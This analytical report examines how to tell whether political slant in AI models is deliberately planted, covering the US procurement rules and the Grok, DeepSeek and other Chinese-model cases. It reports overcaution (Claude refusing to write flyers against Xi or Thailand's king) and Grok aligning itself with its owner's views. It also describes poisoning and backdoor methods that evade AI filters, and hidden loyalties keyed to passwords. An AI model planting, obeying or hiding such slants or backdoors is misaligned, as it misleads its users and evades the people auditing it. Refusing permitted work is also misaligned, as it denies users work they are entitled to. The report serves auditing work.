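The date a slant appears is most useful for narrowing the search. If a model starts to favour construction the day after the building wing publishes its housing plan, the auditor knows which day's changes to ask about. The coincidence is stronger evidence if the company had no update scheduled than if it updates the model every week.

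#### Training data

A thousand training examples that all favour the building wing are better evidence of intent than the lean they produce in the model's output, especially if the examples did not come from the company's usual supplier. In the audit by Marks and colleagues, finding the training data helped expose the hidden objective.

Training data that look clean do not rule out a planted slant. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also describe two newer methods that make poisoned data harder to recognise. In the first, called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though it had exact details of how the attack worked. In the second, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared anywhere in the data, because the model inferred both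 from other examples. These experiments concern backdoors, but they suggest that someone reading the data for political content might miss a planted slant.

#### Change logs and messages

Logs can record who changed a model and when. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that developers digitally sign each saved version so that nobody can secretly replace the model. If the deployed model did not match the signed version, skewed web text could not explain the mismatch.

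Most planted slants would not leave such clear evidence. The second manager's instruction to raters would appear in the log as a routine edit with the proper approval. Logs are also less informative about senior people. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

Messages are the best evidence of motive. If one of the two managers wrote to a colleague that the minister would be grateful for the new line, that message would distinguish the two cases even though the models are identical. Finding no such message is weak evidence of innocence, because people can talk in person. Even a candid message can be ambiguous. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the distinction between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already unclear in human organisations, and "we should be fairer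 to the ministry on housing" could express either.

#### Signs of concealment

Some features of a model are hard to explain unless someone planned them. A model that serves a principal's changing wishes may need a way to recognise that person. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that it might respond to a password, test whether users know things only the principal would know, or identify the principal's writing style. Raters who like construction would never accidentally teach a model to respond to a secret password. The essay also mentions changes to the weights that ordinary training would not produce, such as ones that slow later retraining. Finding one of these features would be far stronger evidence of intent than any lean in the model's outputs, but someone could plant a mild slant on housing without them.

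People can also conceal what they did, for example by deleting log entries or using a colleague's account. Companies keep most of their training data private for commercial reasons, so secrecy alone is not suspicious. A departure from the company's routine is more suspicious, such as one change to the rating instructions that skipped the review every other change went through.

Such evidence and a pattern of answers can together be much more persuasive than either alone. Suppose a skipped review is 20 times as common where someone planted a slant as where nobody did. In the earlier example, the distinctive pattern raised the probability that someone had planted a slant to 38 per cent, and the skipped review would raise it to 92 per cent. If the auditor had found only a general lean, the skipped review would raise the probability from 1.5 per cent to 23 per cent. The calculation assumes that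 innocent companies with the pattern skip reviews no more often than other innocent companies. It also assumes that the auditor didn't search through hundreds of changes until one looked odd.

### A purchasing rule that depends on intent

The US government has made this kind of intent part of its rules for buying models. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, restricts federal agencies to models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example. The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological views in a model's answers, unless the user's own prompt calls for them or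 they are "readily accessible to the end user".

The prohibition on developers therefore covers only judgments that are both intentional and hidden. It does not cover unintended leans or deliberate ones that users can easily find out about. The definition of planted slant is similar but also requires that the judgment benefit a faction. The order's requirement that models be neutral tools is broader, and an agency could read it as covering unintended leans as well.

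The order itself moves quickly from describing outputs to naming their causes. In one example, an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, and the order attributes this to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy.

#### What the guidance asks for

On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The guidance repeats the sentence about intentional encoding unchanged, but its version of the neutrality principle omits DEI as the example of a dogma. It applies to the language models that agencies buy, except those in national security systems, where it only encourages agencies to apply the principles. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

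Agencies have to request four things from every seller: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guides for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about:

- training that affects the factual accuracy of answers
- system prompts and content filters
- changes made to comply with foreign regulations
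- changes made by a reseller
- the results and methods of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts

The longer list would help an agency find a lean, and a system prompt might reveal a deliberate one. But the list does not specifically mention change logs, internal messages or the instructions given to raters, which are the records most likely to show why a developer did something. OMB also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Her first criticism is especially serious for a rule about intent, because a company with something to hide would choose and report its own tests.

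#### How a company could show compliance

A company has to show that nobody there intentionally encoded a hidden partisan judgment. Scores on a neutrality test can't show whether anyone did, because a tampered model can pass, and a model can fail without anyone having tampered with it.

The easiest way for a seller to comply is disclosure. The order directed OMB to let sellers meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A company that publishes its instructions to raters, including the sceptical line about rent controls, has a good argument that the judgment is accessible to users, whatever the manager's motive was. This works only for judgments the company knows about and is willing to admit, and the agency must be able to check that the company used the instructions it published.

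For everything else, the company would have to document its process. It could require two people to approve each change and record their reasons, keep logs that staff cannot alter, and let an outside examiner read them. It could also repeat a training stage from the recorded data and check whether the resulting model has a similar lean. A similar lean would make an undisclosed addition to the training unlikely, but it would not explain why someone chose the recorded data.

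It is also unclear whether a company violates the rule if it discovers an accidental lean and sells the model anyway. In constitutional cases, the McCleskey opinion requires that someone acted at least partly "because of" a harmful effect, not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, a company that keeps slanted ratings because they make its model more useful has not intended the slant. But the executive order does not define "intentionally". A stricter reading could discourage companies from testing their models, because a company that never measures a lean can't be accused of knowingly keeping it.

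Agencies may seldom need to decide whether a slant was deliberate. OMB tells them to write contracts that they can terminate if a seller refuses to correct a violation, and the order gives sellers a reasonable period to correct it. A seller that promptly corrects each reported slant can therefore keep its contract even if the slant was deliberate. This is a sensible way to get better answers, but it does little to deter an insider from planting a slant, because the only consequence is that the slant is removed.

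The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, has been drafting a standard contract clause on the same subject. The first version appeared in its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, that draft repeated the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains that the draft would have let the government assess a system itself, suspend its use until the seller fixed any problems, and charge a non-compliant contractor for removing it.

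After objections from industry, the agency published a substantially revised version for comment in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) mentions a trade-secret exemption from the documentation that contractors would have to provide. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when an industry group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The scope of any exemption matters because companies are likely to regard their training data and instructions to raters as trade secrets. Without access to those records, an agency would have to judge intent mainly from the model's answers and whatever the company chose to disclose.

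## Disputed cases and the explanations companies gave

xAI had to explain three times between February and July 2025 why its chatbot Grok had shown slanted political behaviour. It blamed an employee in February, an unauthorised change in May and the model's own reasoning in July. With DeepSeek, by contrast, outsiders can find a motive for political slant without any explanation from the company, because the Chinese government publishes rules on what AI models may say.

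### The line about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, an X user posted screenshots of Grok 3's system prompt. VentureBeat reports that the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Musk owned xAI, the company that makes Grok, and was working for Trump's administration at the time, so the instruction protected both him and the administration.

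Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was genuine. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk was not involved. He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

The instruction was readable, so nobody had to infer from Grok's answers that someone had interfered. Babuschkin did not make clear whom the employee wanted to help. The employee may have thought the excluded sources were unreliable, or may have guessed that Musk would like the instruction and slanted the model to please him without being asked. The employee's previous job at OpenAI has no obvious bearing on the motive. xAI's internal messages might settle the question, but outsiders have only Babuschkin's account.

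Babuschkin also defended the company by saying that it keeps its system prompts open to users. The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) points out that the prompt itself said it should never be displayed. Babuschkin replied that this instruction was only meant to stop the prompt from appearing in answers by accident. In any case, a user drew attention to the line.

Of the Grok cases, this one comes closest to a planted slant. Someone deliberately wrote an instruction that favoured two named people, and xAI did not announce it. It falls short because there is no evidence that the employee wrote the instruction to benefit them.

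### The replies about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when X users had asked about something else. According to an AFP report published by SpaceDaily, Musk, who was born in South Africa, had earlier accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it answered that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic.

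xAI's statement, which IT-Online quotes, blamed an unauthorised modification to Grok's prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that, by the company's own account, someone had got around its review process for prompt changes.

This admission rules out skewed training text as the main cause, but it does not establish a motive. The subject matches Musk's stated views, so an employee might have chosen it either to please him or to embarrass him. The change was so clumsy that it mostly brought ridicule on the company, which is consistent with either a rogue employee or a hurried order from above. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

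Grok's own answer to the user doesn't help much. A model may correctly report an instruction in its system prompt, but its answer can't establish whether a manager or a lone employee wrote the instruction.

It was also unclear how much of Grok's behaviour the change explained. Soon afterwards, Grok gave an answer that cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not said whether the answer was connected to the same change. A company that blames one bad edit can be tempted to blame it for other problems too, and outsiders can check that explanation only by running the model with and without the edit.

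xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publishing the prompts was the most useful of these measures, because outsiders could now see changes for themselves. In early July, for example, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Some users saw this as a turn to the right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported. Whatever its effect, an instruction that anyone can read and criticise is not a covert one.

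### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Later that week, xAI released Grok 4. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of the 64 citations in its response concerned Musk's views. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that TechCrunch replicated this on several other controversial topics. The reasoning that Grok 4 displayed to users included phrases such as "searching for Elon Musk views".

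In AFP tests published by SpaceDaily, Grok left Musk out of most of its answers. But when asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it checked the polls and then Musk's posts. It cited proposals by Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani but added that measures such as a higher minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision."

Willison (2025), a software developer who documented the searches on his blog, thought there was a good chance that they were unintended. He suggested that Grok has a strange sense of identity, so when asked for its opinion it looks for opinions that it or its owner has already expressed. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later, in a statement that Willison reproduced. The company said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but it also knew that it was xAI's product, so it searched for what the company or Musk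 had said and aligned itself with that.

The displayed reasoning supports this account. The system prompt does too, since *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (The Decoder, 2025) explains that it did not tell Grok to follow Musk. An insider who wanted to plant a loyalty would also be unlikely to choose one that every user could see. However, xAI's explanation does not cover why training produced a model that uses its owner's opinions to guide its own. An engineer could have encouraged this on purpose, or the model could have learned it from text that describes Grok as Musk's creation.

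Changing the question could test the explanation. If Grok searched for Musk because users asked for its opinion, it should do so much less often when asked which side has the stronger case.

xAI responded by revising the prompt. The new version said that basing Grok's preferences on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the underlying model was on its way. The promise of a further fix implies that the cause lay at least partly in the model's weights. It also points to a risk in correcting the prompt alone, which might stop the searches but leave the preference in place. Outsiders would then have lost the evidence that exposed the behaviour. To find out whether the correction went deeper, an auditor would have to switch off web search and check whether Grok still sided with Musk unusually often.

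### How the 2025 updates moved Grok's answers

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper examined changes in Grok over several months. Using Grok's API, reporters asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, which roughly recreated the older versions.

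This is a good way to isolate the effect of the prompts, provided the underlying model stays the same. It would miss any slant that xAI added through training and did not mention in a prompt.

By 11 July, according to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. However, 41 questions are too few to make a strong case from the direction of the shifts alone. Suppose 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each answer were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The real counts may be more lopsided, and the size of each shift matters too.

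Musk's public statements are better evidence. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became "low fertility rates", a concern he often raises. According to The Decoder, the Times also found that an instruction to be "politically incorrect" had shifted Grok's answers to the right, and that xAI later withdrew some changes after Grok made extreme or offensive statements.

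Musk and xAI say they want Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", and Musk has complained that it is too "woke". By their account, the updates corrected an existing lean. The same updates could equally be an attempt to align Grok with Musk's politics. He probably regards his own views as the truth, so the two aims are hard to separate.

Either way, this was not a planted slant, because Musk announced what he was doing and xAI published many of the instructions. But an official who uses Grok to draft a memo may not follow Musk's posts or xAI's GitHub page. It is therefore debatable whether such a judgment is "readily accessible to the end user", as the US executive order on ideological neutrality requires.

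Inferring a company's intent from its model's answers can be misleading. Musk wanted Grok to be less progressive, but a third of its answers moved left, and it became more progressive on abortion and discrimination. An auditor who had seen only those answers would have concluded that he wanted a more progressive model.

Publishing the prompts has not made Grok fully transparent either, since Convovo's requests to Grok 4.7 in 2026 still carried hidden text.

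### DeepSeek and the Chinese rules

Chinese regulations from 2023 require AI companies to promote "core socialist values", according to tportal's *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove*. They also forbid output that could incite subversion or damage the country's image. Companies whose systems could mobilise the public must pass security reviews and register their algorithms. These rules are public, and they give developers who follow them a reason to make their models favour the Communist Party.

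In the best-known measurement, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* states that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

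The gap between DeepSeek and the American models was much wider in Chinese than in English. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. If it asked all of them in both languages, the gap is about five answers in English, which could be chance, and about 18 in Chinese, which is much harder to dismiss. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the cause can't be a filter that DeepSeek applies on its website.

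The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has a clear interest in the result. When it published the evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The choice of models to compare also matters. MeriTalk (2025) points out that CAISI left out Grok, which others had found to generate misinformation.

Academic work, however, supports the direction of the finding. CEIAS, a research institute, summarises a 2026 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that put 145 sensitive political questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for Western ones. Some of the answers they did give were subtly evasive. When asked about internet censorship, one model wrote that the authorities manage the internet according to law, and did not mention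 the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

#### The part that training text could explain

According to that study, state pressure may not be the only cause, because Chinese models also learn from text that reflects the country's politics. A study in *Nature* gives this explanation some support. Fortune (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China’s Censorship Is Shaping American AI* explains that the models were also much more likely to side with Beijing when the researchers asked sensitive questions in Chinese instead of English. Neither company had an evident reason to want this, but state media make up a large share of the text available in Chinese.

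Training text would probably make DeepSeek's models lean somewhat towards Beijing even if nobody at the company had intended it. It is a weaker explanation for the refusals, because American models trained on some of the same propaganda seldom refuse. Most likely, DeepSeek deliberately restricted its models and the training text added to the effect, but the tests can't show how much each contributed.

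#### Later tests

In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and included an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, for comparison. In Chinese, both models' answers matched about 26 per cent of party talking points. Kimi's answers matched 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones, and the difference between 12 and 26 per cent doesn't show that Chinese models had become more partisan.

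CAISI (2026) evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring but reported only on its capabilities and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, covers capabilities, security and safeguards. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. He pointed out that CAISI is required to do this work under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

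*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test of DeepSeek V4 Flash by CTGT, an American AI company. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it, which helps separate political evasion from general caution. DeepSeek's model refused the sensitive questions or gave answers that flattered China. CTGT then trained a new model on DeepSeek's outputs and found that the censorship did not carry over. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the new one lacked the censorship.

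Chinese models also differ considerably from one another. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Between 17 and 41 per cent of the answers were balanced, depending on the model, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found that some openly criticised the government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. All these companies work under the same national rules, so each company's training data and decisions must account for some of the difference.

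### Accusations in 2026

Public rules make it hard to describe DeepSeek's lean as entirely covert, even if many users don't know about them. An accusation against Alibaba goes further. In *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, a newsletter from early 2026, Colville claimed to have proof that the company's Qwen models are broadly aligned to give foreign audiences "positive messaging" about China. That would mean quietly promoting the government to readers abroad, beyond avoiding forbidden subjects at home. If Alibaba had trained Qwen to do that without disclosing it, the result would meet the definition of a planted slant. Favourable answers alone would not prove that it had, because Chinese training text could produce them too.

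Albergotti also reports US officials' fears that wide use of Chinese models could gradually bring American opinion closer to Beijing's and that the models could contain hidden backdoors. He notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of backdoors.

American companies have faced the milder charge that their models are less likely to criticise authoritarian governments than democratic ones. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, found this pattern in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand, citing safety.

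This is a matched-pair test, and its result looks like loyalty to Xi. Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, offered more ordinary explanations. He said the refusals may protect users in countries where insulting a ruler can lead to prison, and that the companies have paid too little attention to the problem. Anthropic replied that its newer models are less likely to refuse without good reason. OpenAI pointed to its published guidelines, which tell its models not to avoid a subject just because it is controversial.

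The safety explanation fits the pattern well, since Thailand's king benefits as much as Xi and no American company has an obvious reason to serve both. An auditor could also test it, because a model that refuses on the grounds that the user could be imprisoned should write the flyer more readily for someone who says they live in Canada.

The US Federal Trade Commission is considering a rule that would make companies disclose political bias they have programmed into their products. A company that had planted a slant would have to admit it or break the law. A company whose product leaned by accident might have nothing to disclose, so regulators would still have to work out whether an undisclosed slant was planted or accidental.

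### What settled the cases

Statistics alone did not establish intent in any of these cases. The decisive evidence for the February and May edits was an instruction that a user had exposed and an admission by the company. For Grok 4, it was the model's displayed reasoning. The Times measured a real shift in Grok's answers, but could link it to xAI's decisions only because it had the old prompts and Musk's posts. DeepSeek's test scores can't establish a motive, but the law provides one.

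The size of an effect was also a poor guide to whether someone intended it. The most lopsided figure, 54 of 64 citations, comes from the Grok case with the most convincing innocent explanation. The February instruction is the clearest example of a deliberate edit in favour of named people, but it would have affected only answers that drew on sources critical of Musk or Trump, so a questionnaire on taxes and abortion would have missed it.

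Nearly all the evidence about Grok came from text that outsiders could read, either a changed system prompt or the model's visible reasoning. An employee who altered the ratings or training examples would leave no similar public evidence. These cases also became known because the model's behaviour was conspicuous, as when it brought up South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other subjects. If a model put housing construction first in 55 per cent of its memos, no single memo would look unusual to a user, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that planted slants that small are rare.
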